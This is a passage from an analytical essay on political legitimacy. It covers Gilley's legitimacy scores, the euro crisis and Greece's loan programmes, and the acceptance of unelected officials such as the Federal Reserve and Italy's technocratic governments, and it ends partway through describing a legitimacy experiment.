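Approval of leaders and the survival of regimes are indirect signs of legitimacy. Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, tried to measure it more directly for 72 states, with 83% of the world's population, around 2000. He combined six survey questions, on topics such as human rights, the police and the political system, with three measures of behaviour: how often protests turned violent, voter turnout, and how far the state relied on taxes that are easy to evade. The table gives his overall scores, from 0 to 10, alongside scores from the survey questions alone.

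| State | Overall rank | Overall score | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12 | 6.62 | 6.31 |
| China | 13 | 6.58 | 8.50 |
| South Korea | 30 | 5.45 | 5.36 |
| Indonesia | 38 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| Egypt | 40 | 5.01 | 8.64 |

On the survey questions alone, Egypt scored highest of the 72 states and China second. In February 2011 mass protests forced Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, from office after almost thirty years. Opinion may have changed in the intervening decade, but the example is a reason not to treat a very high survey score as loyalty a government can rely on. The behavioural measures have faults too, since turnout is weak evidence of consent where candidates do not really compete.

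The overall scores were higher in states with good government (a correlation of 0.73), civil liberties (0.62) and falling poverty (0.49, using infant mortality). Gilley (2007) reports in *Thick or Thin?* that such correlations were weaker outside the West, at 0.27 for civil liberties and 0.32 for economic growth. He concludes that people value rights, development and good government about equally. He also thinks autocracies rarely stay legitimate for long, because either citizens' values change or the promised material rewards do not arrive. Huntington described the same two ways of losing legitimacy.

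The sociologist Andrew Dawson analyzed data on 82 countries from 1989 to 2014 and found a strong negative association between democracy and legitimacy after controlling for other factors. Fear may raise the scores of autocracies, and free debate may make citizens of democracies harder to please. But if the finding is right, elections do not make a state more popular, and their advantage must be something else.

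### Regimes that survived ruin and autocracies that stayed rich

Some governments have survived much worse failures than Suharto's. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe stayed in office through the hyperinflation of 2008 after his supporters' violence drove his opponent out of a presidential run-off. Political killings by the state averaged about 880 a year under Mugabe, according to Guriev and Treisman's data. The army removed him in 2017, but his party kept power. Both regimes fit the exception Lipset made for governments that rule by force.

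Other autocracies need less violence to stay in power. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, note that early optimism about democracy cooled as many new democracies proved unstable and more countries came under stable "competitive authoritarian" regimes, which let an opposition contest elections on unfair terms. Huntington's dilemma can still apply to the legitimacy of these regimes, but it does not predict whether or when a regime that loses legitimacy will fall.

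Rich autocracies are a problem for the other half of the theory. According to Treisman, only three groups of countries have ever had incomes above about $25,000 per head: developed democracies, a handful of dictatorships with huge oil revenues, and Singapore. He argues that the Persian Gulf monarchies became rich without modernising, since they have little manufacturing, few women in paid work and less education than their wealth suggests. Oil also lets rulers buy support with cheap fuel and state jobs. This is plausible, although setting aside the oil states removes most of the counterexamples. China's income per head was under $15,000 in 2016, and Treisman considers authoritarian rule quite common at that level. The survival of authoritarian rule in China up to then therefore did not contradict the theory.

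### Replacing a government without replacing the system

The crisis that ended Suharto's rule also struck three neighbouring economies, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Country | Output in 1998 | The government | The political system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | −13% | President resigned after deadly riots | Replaced by competitive elections |
| South Korea | −5% | Opposition won the presidency | Unchanged |
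| Thailand | −8% | Prime minister resigned and a rival coalition took over | Unchanged |
| Malaysia | −7% | Prime minister stayed and jailed his former deputy | Unchanged |

South Korea held its presidential election on 18 December 1997, two weeks after agreeing to an IMF rescue. Voters narrowly chose Kim Dae-jung, whom a military court had sentenced to death under Chun. His government closed banks and made it easier for companies to dismiss workers, and in the same months about 3.5 million people handed in gold jewellery to help the country repay its debts. National pride partly explains this, but Kim was also a new president asking for sacrifices in a crisis he had not caused. Suharto did not have that advantage when he raised the price of petrol.

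South Korea was several times richer than Indonesia and had a milder recession, so elections cannot fully explain its peaceful change of government. Thailand was poorer than South Korea and also changed its government peacefully, but its army overthrew an elected prime minister in 2006, when the economy was growing. Malaysia's government survived a deep recession even though it had little fear of losing an election.

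Guriev and Treisman's analysis of the Gallup data suggests why replacing leaders helps. In democracies, approval was about 15 points higher in the six months after an election that brought in a new leader, but only about 5 points higher after one that kept the old leader. In milder autocracies, approval was about 19 points higher after an election that changed the leader, while re-elected rulers got no clear benefit. People evidently give a new leader credit before there are any results to judge, a fresh start that a ruler who cannot be replaced never gets.

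Support based on results is conditional because it gives people no reason to accept a bad year. Gilley says a citizen grants legitimacy if she supports the government because it is creating jobs for the country, but not if she supports it because she has a job herself. In both cases, she has less reason to support it when the jobs disappear. Elections give citizens another reason to keep obeying, since they can expect to remove the government soon and may do better under the next one. Elections also let officials and soldiers stay loyal to the state while the government changes, whereas Suharto's ministers had to choose between him and the crowds.

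This protection weakens if one elected government after another fails. CDDRL's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a summary of Stanford research, reports that satisfaction with democracy in Argentina, Brazil, Greece and Spain has fallen steeply in economic crises since 2005 and risen again in better times. Some dissatisfied voters turn from the usual parties to leaders who promise results and restrict freedoms. Many Salvadorans still support their elected president, Nayib Bukele, who has reduced crime under a years-long state of emergency.

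## The European Union: output legitimacy before and after the euro crisis

Greek and Spanish voters replaced their governments during the slump that began in 2008, but many of the decisions that affected them most came from bodies they could not vote out. One was the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The European Union (EU) has some democratic authorization, because elected national ministers and a directly elected parliament approve most of its laws. The EU's defenders relied mainly on results to justify the powers that no election controls. Europeans have a free press and can criticise the EU without fear, so their survey answers are easier to interpret than those of Chinese respondents.

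### Majone's case for independent regulators

*The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) argues that elections make it hard for governments to commit to long-term policies. A government that may lose office in four years has little reason to adopt policies that pay off in ten, and it cannot stop its successor from reversing them. For example, once a water company has laid its pipes, a minister could win votes by forcing prices below cost. A company that expects this will not invest. An independent regulator makes the promise of fair prices more credible because the minister no longer sets them.

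The same problem arises between countries. If several governments agree to fine factories that pollute, each has a reason to spare its own, and the others may not notice. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and checks that members obey them, makes such agreements more reliable by supervising the governments.

Majone thought independent regulators should still be accountable. He wanted each to have a narrow goal, so that others could judge it by its results, and to give reasons for its decisions. He thought elected politicians should be able to overrule a regulator, but that doing so should be public and somewhat difficult politically. In Germany, for example, the economics minister can allow a merger that the cartel office has blocked, but must first ask another independent body for its opinion. Majone thought elected politicians should make decisions that involve a conflict of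 values, such as between a cleaner environment and jobs. He also wanted to leave income redistribution to national governments, because he thought only fairly homogeneous societies could settle it legitimately.

The ECB already worried him by these standards months before the euro began. An ordinary parliamentary majority could change the law that protected Germany's central bank, but changing the ECB's status requires a treaty amendment that every member state must accept.

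### Moravcsik's case for indirect control

*In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik, 2002) argued that critics were comparing the EU with an ideal democracy that existed nowhere. National ministers, who answered to voters at home, had to approve its laws by at least 74% of their weighted votes. The EU could spend no more than about 1.3% of its members' combined output, had no police force, and employed fewer people than a modest city. Its courts and regulators did work that national democracies also give to unelected officials.

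Moravcsik also thought that voters had good reason to ignore the EU. In most of western Europe, they cared most about health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxes, none of which was mainly an EU responsibility. He therefore thought that more European elections would not make people much more interested in the EU.

Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, replied that even the least demanding theories of democracy require a contest over leadership and policy, which the EU lacks. Indirect control through national governments is a poor substitute, because a Dutch voter who dislikes a European law can help remove the Dutch government but not the other governments that voted for it.

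Few Europeans protested about this before the crisis. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, explains that they rarely dealt with the EU directly. They paid national tax offices, obeyed national courts and blamed their own government for unwelcome rules, even those that came from the EU. The member states' legitimacy therefore protected the EU, an effect he calls legitimacy intermediation.

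This protection did not extend to the ECB or the European Court of Justice, because elected governments take no part in their decisions. Both had to rely on output legitimacy alone. The EU's output was also limited, because the vetoes that protected members from unwelcome laws prevented joint action on problems they could no longer solve alone, such as competition to cut corporate taxes.

The EU could govern with little input legitimacy as long as it did not impose large and obvious losses on people. Moravcsik himself expected the arrangement to last "barring a severe crisis".

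### One interest rate for unlike economies

Suppose that the ECB's policy lets people in two countries, North and South, borrow at 3% a year. Prices and wages rise by 1% a year in North and 4% in South (all these figures are invented). The real interest rate, meaning the cost of borrowing after inflation, is

North: 3% − 1% = 2%

South: 3% − 4% = −1%

A Southern family that borrows to buy a flat will repay less in purchasing power than it borrowed. As many families do this, builders hire more workers and wages rise even faster. In the North, borrowing is expensive and spending is weak, which keeps inflation low. The shared interest rate therefore widens the differences between the two economies.

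After ten years, prices have risen by 48% in South and 10% in North, so Southern goods are now about a third more expensive relative to Northern ones. If South had its own currency, it could devalue and make its exports cheaper at once. Inside the euro, it has to hold down wages and prices instead.

Scharpf's *Political Legitimacy in a Non-optimal Currency Area* (2013) describes a similar process in the euro's first decade. Interest rates were too high for Germany, which had a recession from 2001 to 2005, and too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, which borrowed heavily from abroad. Several economists, mostly American, had predicted this kind of divergence, but the Commission had expected trade within the single currency to make the economies more alike. Meanwhile, the ECB was succeeding by its own measure because it kept average inflation low, as its mandate required.

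After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, foreign lending largely stopped. The countries that depended on it fell into deep recessions, which reduced tax revenue just as their governments had to rescue banks. Investors began to doubt that governments unable to print their own money would repay their debts, and demanded higher interest, which made default more likely. Reckless public spending, which many politicians blamed for the crisis, was part of the cause in Greece, but Ireland and Spain had very low public debt before the crisis.

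Scharpf points out that devaluation makes imports and foreign holidays more expensive for rich and poor alike, whereas wage cuts fall on employees. By his account, the Commission expected mass unemployment to help force wages down.

### Greece from the first loan to the referendum

In October 2009 Greece elected a Socialist government under George Papandreou, who had promised to spend more. His ministers then revealed that the budget deficit was several times the earlier official forecast. The final figure was more than 15% of national output.

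By the following spring Greece could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford. In May 2010 the other euro countries and the IMF agreed to lend it €110 billion in instalments. In return the Greek government cut public-sector pay and pensions and raised sales tax. Officials from the Commission, the ECB and the IMF, together known as the Troika, checked progress before each payment. Their agreements with borrowing countries specified which laws to change, which state companies to sell and how many public jobs to cut.

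In October 2011 Papandreou sought Greek voters' consent by announcing a referendum on the terms of a second loan. The German and French leaders objected, and lending stopped until Greece made its intentions clear. He cancelled the vote within days and resigned. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, replaced him without an election, in the same month that another unelected economist, Mario Monti, became prime minister of Italy.

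The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment passed 27%. In January 2015 voters elected Syriza, Alexis Tsipras's left-wing party, which had promised to end the cuts. After five months of failed negotiations, Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms. The ECB refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, which were losing deposits quickly. The government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras agreed to a third programme with conditions at least as harsh, because the alternative was probably to leave the euro.

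| Vote | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Socialists win with 44% | First loan and spending cuts |
| June 2012 | Socialists fall to 12%, conservatives come first | A coalition of both continues the programme |
| January 2015 | Syriza wins with 36% | The existing programme is extended during talks |
| July 2015 | 61% reject the creditors' terms | A third programme |
| September 2015 | Syriza wins again with 35% | Syriza carries out the third programme |

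Greek voters changed their leaders, as South Koreans had in 1997, but each new government had to carry out much the same policy. The voters could not remove the German chancellor, the president of the ECB or the head of the IMF.

The creditor governments also answered to voters, who were guaranteeing the loans and had not caused the Greek deficit. Slovakia's government fell in October 2011 over its contribution to a rescue fund. Greece had chosen to borrow, and without the loans it would have had to close most of its deficit immediately. Polls consistently found that a large majority of Greeks wanted to keep the euro. Tsipras's re-election suggests that some voters had accepted the third programme, although many others did not vote. Greeks therefore consented to parts of the arrangement but had little influence over its terms.

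### Losing both kinds of legitimacy

By 2013 unemployment exceeded 25% in Greece and Spain, and more than half of the young people looking for work there could not find it. Scharpf concluded that the euro's governing bodies had lost most of their output legitimacy because their policies had not produced a recovery.

Scharpf argued that the crisis had also destroyed the input legitimacy that the EU had drawn from its members. Before Portugal's 2011 election, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the loan conditions whoever won. Parliaments in the creditor countries voted on rescue funds that most of them could not realistically reject. People could now see that unwelcome policies came from Brussels and Frankfurt, so their own governments no longer protected the EU from blame. A German minister answers to German voters, who can authorise sacrifices by Germany but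 not by Portugal. Scharpf wrote that, for the Portuguese, the conditions therefore amounted to being "ruled by foreign governments".

South Korea's experience suggests that outside control alone does not have this effect. In December 1997 the IMF also made the leading presidential candidates promise to honour its loan conditions, and the new president still won wide support. But South Korea had its own currency, which fell sharply and made its exports cheap, and its economy was growing fast again by 1999. Greeks had endured five years of loan conditions by their referendum and had seen little improvement.

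This comparison fits a claim in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt 2019) that input and output can make up for each other. People may accept an unelected body that works well, or a policy that works badly if they had a large say in it. Good process, or throughput, cannot replace either. Even if the Troika had published every document and consulted every trade union, unemployed Greeks would still have had no jobs and no vote on the terms.

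Bad process can do harm, however, even when it helps produce better results. As the crisis went on, EU officials began to apply the budget rules more flexibly while denying it, which Schmidt calls reinterpreting the rules "by stealth". This improved economic results, but officials still appeared to be enforcing rules that did not work. Schmidt (2022), in *European Emergency Politics and the Question of Legitimacy*, also criticises secret letters in which the ECB threatened to withdraw its support from countries in trouble unless their elected governments cut spending immediately.

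When the EU failed to deliver good results, it had little input legitimacy to fall back on, like the governments Lipset described as effective but illegitimate. Unlike those governments, it had democratic member states, which kept running schools, courts and elections while trust in the EU collapsed.

### Whether trust followed unemployment

The Eurobarometer, a regular survey for the European Commission, records whether people in every member state say they tend to trust the EU. The table shows their answers alongside approximate EU-wide unemployment.

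| Year | Tend to trust the EU | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 57% | 7.5% |
| End of 2012 | 33% | 11% |
| Spring 2014 | 31% | 11% |
| 2019 | 43% | 7% |
| Spring 2025 | 52% | 6% |

Scharpf notes that trust fell steeply although the EU's institutions had not become less democratic in any obvious way. He infers that people who said they trusted the EU had been judging mainly its results. The figures up to 2014 support this, but trust then recovered more slowly than employment. By 2019 unemployment was below its 2007 level, while trust was still 14 points lower than in 2007.

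The starting point exaggerates this gap, because 57% was an unusually high reading. In surveys shortly before and after it, trust was between 45% and 50%. Trust had nearly returned to its usual pre-crisis level by 2019 and was slightly above it by 2025. Britain's departure in 2020 also raised the average a little, since the British trusted the EU less than most.

Employment was not the only influence on trust in the EU. German unemployment fell during the crisis, but Germans' trust in the EU also fell heavily, perhaps because they resented guaranteeing other countries' debts. Across the EU, trust dropped from 40% to 32% between the spring and autumn of 2015, when more than a million refugees and migrants were arriving, although unemployment was falling. Trust rose during the pandemic, although unemployment was rising. People seem to have judged the EU by how well it handled whatever problem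 was most urgent, and Germans and Greeks could be dissatisfied with the same policy for opposite reasons.

The recovery in trust was also uneven. Most Greeks trusted the EU before the crisis. Ten years after the referendum, trust in Greece remained well below the European average, although unemployment had fallen from more than 27% to roughly 10%. This suggests that harsh treatment can leave distrust that persists after results improve. But Greek incomes had not fully recovered, so poor results may explain part of the distrust.

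### Recovery and joint borrowing

A defender of rule by results can reply that the unelected bodies eventually succeeded. In July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the panic in the bond markets subsided. No country left the euro, and Greece finished its last loan programme in 2018. Trust recovered without a large increase in citizens' control over the EU.

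The reply is strongest for the ECB. Germany's central bank and many German economists thought that Draghi's plan to buy government bonds exceeded the ECB's powers. But most national leaders and the European Parliament tacitly accepted the plan, and the ECB never had to use it. Schmidt thinks one could argue that saving the euro outweighed the doubts about accountability. She is more critical of the austerity that national leaders imposed, which did not produce good results and which they gradually softened. Crediting the whole crisis policy with the recovery therefore means crediting austerity too, although austerity may have delayed the recovery.

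The EU responded to the pandemic very differently than it had to the euro crisis. In July 2020 national leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion jointly and give more than half of it to member states as grants. Germany had long opposed shared debt but agreed to it after months of talks with France. Schmidt thinks few outside observers would doubt that the economic response produced good results overall.

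The EU's 2020 recovery fund is weak evidence that results can replace democratic authorization. Every elected government could veto it, and four of the more frugal ones bargained down the share of grants. Every member state also had to ratify the borrowing. The fund made few immediate demands on citizens, since repayment will continue until 2058. Greece in 2015 was a much harder test of legitimacy, because people there had to accept heavy losses.

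### Who decides what counts as a good result

Schmidt discusses the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's proposal to judge an emergency measure by whether its benefits outweigh its harm to democracy. Kreuder-Sonnen recognises that the answer may depend on whether the winners, the losers or independent observers are judging. A German official could point out that the euro survived, the banking system did not collapse and Greece balanced its budget. A Greek who lost her job could reply that the economy shrank by a quarter and was still smaller in 2025 than before the crisis. They would agree on the facts but disagree about how much each result matters.

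Better economics would not have fully resolved this disagreement, because it was partly about who should bear the losses. Scharpf compares the austerity programme with an alternative in which richer members paid for a large increase in spending in the south. He doubts that either would have restored the southern economies quickly. Austerity placed most of the cost on debtor countries and protected creditors and exporters in the north. The alternative would have relieved poverty in the south at the expense of northern taxpayers and public services.

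Even a choice of statistics can favour one side. In 2011 the EU gave the Commission power to monitor members' economies through a set of indicators, soon eleven in number. A current-account deficit (roughly, spending more abroad than a country earns there) counted as a warning sign above 4% of national output, but a surplus counted only above 6%, although one country's surplus is another's deficit. The Commission could demand changes in national policy and propose yearly fines of 0.1% of output for countries that refused. The fines would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted to stop them.

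Within a country, voters can settle such questions by majority, and the losers usually accept the result because they belong to the same political community. Scharpf doubts that this would work across the EU, which has no strong common identity and few shared media or parties. If Europeans had voted as a single electorate in 2015, the creditor countries would easily have outvoted Greece, and Greeks would have had little reason to feel that they had governed themselves. He expects a real electoral contest over the euro to deepen the conflict between north and south.

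An AI system given the ECB's task might have noticed sooner that a good average concealed a boom in Spain and a slump in Germany. Someone would still have had to tell it how many jobs in one country were worth a given loss to taxpayers in another. Majone wanted elected politicians to make such choices. In the euro crisis, those of Greece and Germany disagreed, and the Germans largely prevailed because Greece needed their money.

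## Central banks and technocratic governments: why some unelected officials are accepted

Democracies have long let unelected officials make decisions that affect everyone. Central bankers set interest rates, which influence mortgages, wages and jobs, and parliaments have sometimes asked an economist from outside politics to run the whole government. Such officials are called technocrats because they hold power through expertise rather than election. If citizens accept them for their results, that supports the argument that good results can replace democratic authorization, and the support comes from countries where people can speak freely. But elected politicians choose these officials, limit their powers and can usually take the powers back, so citizens may be accepting them as much because of these controls as because of their results.

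### What makes an official accountable

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that "accountability" has become a vague word for good government, and defines it narrowly. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist.

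This definition excludes several things that resemble accountability. A water regulator who puts all her files online is transparent, but she is not accountable until a particular body can question her. Consulting residents before she sets prices doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what an official has already done. If a committee questions her but nobody can act on her answers, she is only supplying information.

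The consequences can be informal, such as a humiliating appearance on television, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Auditors, for example, usually expose waste and leave parliament to punish it. An official who risks only bad publicity can therefore be accountable in Bovens's sense, though perhaps not accountable enough, which he treats as a separate question.

### Tucker's conditions for independence

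Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, has tried to work out when a democracy should protect officials from everyday politics. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise is not a sufficient reason, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. He thinks Majone gave a better reason, which is that independent officials can make more credible promises than politicians.

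Suppose that unemployment is 5% and everyone expects prices to rise by 2% next year, so employers and unions agree wages on that basis. The government then cuts interest rates before an election. Prices rise by 5%, labour becomes cheaper in real terms than employers had expected, and unemployment falls to 4%. The following year, workers expect 5% inflation and demand wages to match, so inflation of 5% no longer creates extra jobs and unemployment returns to 5%. The country would have been better off keeping inflation at 2%, but few people will believe a promise to do so from a government that needs votes. They have more reason to believe an unelected central banker whose reputation depends on hitting the target.

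Tucker adds conditions that limit when this argument can justify rule by experts. The agency's aim must have wide public support, and the legislature must set an objective clear enough for outsiders to check whether the agency meets it. He sees a much weaker case for an independent environmental agency than for an independent central bank, because voters disagree deeply about the environment, while hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation. He would also keep independent agencies from making major choices about distribution or basic values.

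Agencies must also explain how they use their discretion. Baltensperger (2019), reviewing Tucker's book in *Tucker, Paul*, summarises this as agencies' duty to set out the principles behind their decisions, so that people can see whether policy is consistent.

Tucker's conditions apply most strictly to agencies that neither the executive nor the legislature can easily influence. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) contrasts these with agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, which the president can influence daily, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which depends on Congress for its yearly budget. He thinks how well an agency is protected from such influence usually reflects a balance of political forces rather than any principle.

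### How the US Federal Reserve meets these conditions

Congress told the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. This mandate is less clear than Tucker would like, because measures that reduce inflation can also increase unemployment, and the Fed chose its own inflation target of 2%. In Britain the finance minister sets the target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter of explanation if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point.

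The president nominates the Fed's seven governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered 14-year terms, which should stop one president from quickly replacing them all, and the president can remove them only "for cause". But the governors hold only seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. The heads of regional Reserve Banks hold the other five. Local commercial banks own these Reserve Banks, as the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) explains, so the chain from voters to these five officials is long and runs partly through private institutions.

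The Fed publishes a statement after each meeting and minutes three weeks later. Its chair answers journalists' questions and testifies to Congress twice a year. Senators can condemn the Fed's record, but they cannot dismiss a governor for a bad forecast or cut the Fed's budget. Their main power is to change the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Congress could list the acts that justify removal, prescribe a procedure or abolish the for-cause protection. An essay from the Cato Institute says an independent central bank exists "at the assembly's pleasure", under a mandate that the assembly can rewrite.

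The Fed therefore meets Bovens's definition, although Congress would have to pass a new law to impose the strongest consequence. It complies less well with Tucker's ban on big distributional choices. Higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, and the workers who lose their jobs may gain little from stable prices. A defender can reply that Congress made the main choice when it set the mandate and that many of these effects reverse when rates fall, but this is less convincing in a crisis, when a central bank may have to decide whom to rescue. Baltensperger considers it unresolved how an agency should act when it could contain a crisis only by going beyond its familiar powers, as the European Central Bank arguably did in 2012.

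### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Donald Trump repeatedly attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, for refusing to cut interest rates. In August 2025 he went further and announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Trump cited an accusation, which Cook denies, that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. Lower courts kept her in office while she challenged the decision.

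The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Powell. The Financial Times' *US supreme court blocks Donald Trump from sacking Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped it in April 2026, after a Republican lawmaker threatened to hold up the nomination of Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell. The Senate's power over appointments thus protected the Fed from the president.

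On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that the six conservative justices let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent. The Court made an exception for the Fed by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that if governors could lose their jobs over any alleged misstep, they would keep that in mind when they voted. The majority held that Cook, a Fed governor, was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before being removed, but did not decide whether the accusation against her, if true, would justify removal.

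Trump's side has a serious democratic argument. Americans elected him and not Cook, so by input legitimacy alone, giving him more control over the Fed should make it more legitimate. But Americans also elect Congress, which deliberately limited the president's power. Roberts wrote that any change "must come from Congress, not the courts" (quoted in Mueller 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*). The two sides disagreed about which elected body could take back the Fed's power, and by what procedure, but neither claimed that good results entitled the Fed to govern itself.

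In October, Trump set up a three-member committee to investigate Cook. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports that it planned a closed hearing for 14 December. On paper, this process satisfies every part of Bovens's definition, since Cook could explain herself, the committee could question and judge her, and she might lose her job. Cook refused to attend. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already taken, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Its members are Trump's top economic adviser and two other people he chose for government posts. If Cook did commit fraud, the Fed's independence is no reason to spare her the consequences. But a forum whose members have already decided cannot judge her explanation fairly, and other governors may conclude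 that voting for high interest rates is dangerous.

So far Trump has not obtained the lower rates he wanted. In September 2026 the Fed, under Warsh, raised rates for the first time in three years. WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* reports that underlying inflation was 3.3% that month and that Warsh speaks to the president more readily than Powell did. The dispute shows that judges and legislators were willing to defend the Fed's independence, though the Court did so narrowly. It is much weaker evidence of whether ordinary Americans accept that independence.

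### Monti and Draghi in Italy

Italy has twice in recent years chosen technocrats to run its government, a much wider job than setting interest rates. Its constitution allows this because the prime minister does not need a seat in parliament. Parliament and regional delegates elect the president, who nominates the prime minister. Both chambers of parliament must then approve the new government in a vote of confidence, and either can later bring it down.

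Silvio Berlusconi resigned in November 2011, after he had lost his majority and Italy's borrowing costs had passed 7%. President Giorgio Napolitano asked Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, to form a government, and Monti chose a cabinet with no party politicians. The lower house approved it by 556 votes to 61. Monti raised the retirement age and brought back a property tax on family homes. Polls put his approval above 70% at first, but it fell below 50% as the recession deepened. In December 2012 Berlusconi's party withdrew its support, and Monti resigned once parliament had passed the budget.

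Monti then led a coalition in the February 2013 election, which let voters judge him directly. The coalition won just under 11% of the vote, while the Five Star Movement, a new party hostile to the whole political establishment, won more than 25%.

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, became prime minister in February 2021, after the governing coalition collapsed during the pandemic. The lower house approved his government by 535 votes to 56. Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, call it fully technocratic, but 15 of its 23 ministers were party politicians. Draghi had an easier task than Monti because he had European recovery money to spend, and most polls continued to show majority approval. Even so, three parties in his coalition refused to back him in a confidence vote in July 2022, and he resigned the next day.

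Draghi did not stand in the election that September. Brothers of Italy, the only large party that had stayed in opposition to him, won with 26% of the vote, up from 4% in 2018. Much of that gain came from voters who had previously supported its allies on the right, some of which had been in Draghi's government, so it was not simply a verdict on Draghi. Monti's result was closer to a verdict on him, though people who had welcomed him in an emergency could reasonably prefer another party afterwards.

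Both men had indirect democratic authorization, because citizens had elected the parliament that installed them and could remove them. Both governed with full powers for less than eighteen months. Monti lost office after his popularity had fallen, but Draghi was still popular when he lost it, so good results did not keep him in office once the parties stopped supporting him. Italians tolerated technocrats for a limited time under parliament's control, but that is little evidence of how they would have reacted to one whom parliament could not dismiss.

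### Which tasks people would give to experts

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 58% thought it would be good for experts, not elected officials, to make decisions according to what they considered best for the country. A median of 77% thought representative democracy was good, so many people must have approved of both. They may have imagined experts advising politicians, who would still make the decisions.

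An experiment by the political scientist Eri Bertsou, one of the studies on which Vittori and colleagues build, separated these roles. In 2017, Bertsou asked 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece which of two ways of making a policy they preferred. Each had three stages: designing the policy, taking the final decision and carrying it out. Bertsou randomly assigned each stage to elected representatives, a committee of independent experts or European Union bodies, and the final decision could also go to a referendum. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice because every feature varies at random.

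The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a process when experts replaced elected representatives at each stage.

| Issue | Designing the policy | Taking the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five issues | +9 | No clear difference | +9 |
| Climate change | +18 | +7.5 | +18 |
| Security | +10 | No clear difference | +12 |
| Immigration | +7 | No clear difference | +7 |
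| Same-sex partnerships | +6 | No clear difference | +5 |

On taxes, wages and pensions, the fifth issue, experts gained 5 points for design and again made no clear difference to the decision.

Contrary to Bertsou's expectation, people in six of the seven countries did not prefer to have elected representatives take the final decision. Only Poles favoured parliament, by 8 points. This was not a flat rejection of technocrats, but experts lost their advantage at this stage, where power is greatest, except on climate change. A referendum made a process about 5 points more popular than a parliamentary vote did, so people dissatisfied with politicians did not simply want to hand the decision to someone more qualified.

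The appeal of experts may partly reflect dislike of politicians, since it was concentrated among people with low or medium trust in politics. Respondents were also not told whether parliament could overrule the committee or dismiss its members, and some may have assumed that it could.

Vittori and colleagues tested similar questions on 5,008 Italians in August 2021, six months into Draghi's government. Participants read about decisions on inheritance tax and on legalising soft drugs, taken by parliament, by experts or by citizens in a referendum, with or without advice from the others. They liked referendums best and rated experts' decisions no higher than parliament's. In some cases they rated parliament's decision higher if it had consulted experts first. Both issues divided Italians sharply, and neither would suit an independent agency under Tucker's conditions, so the result does not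 show that people would object to experts setting interest rates.

Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, also found that preferences depend on the subject of the decision. People would give experts the largest say on technical issues and citizens the largest say on ideological ones. They associated experts mainly with output legitimacy and citizens with input legitimacy. They thought politicians contributed least to either, but still wanted all three groups involved.

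### Whether people want influence or the right outcome

Other experiments have tested whether having a say makes people accept a decision they dislike. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two, both with samples of the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when they got the outcome they wanted, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for the idea that citizens prefer to have little involvement in politics. If he is right, an official who gave people what they wanted might not also need to give them a vote.

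*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that Engel and colleagues published in 2024. Participants, mostly students, earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to charity. By default, the money went to one of ten organisations chosen at random, but participants could pay a small sum to help choose instead. Under one rule, the most popular organisation received everything. Under another, the top three shared the money, and under a third, each organisation's share grew with its votes.

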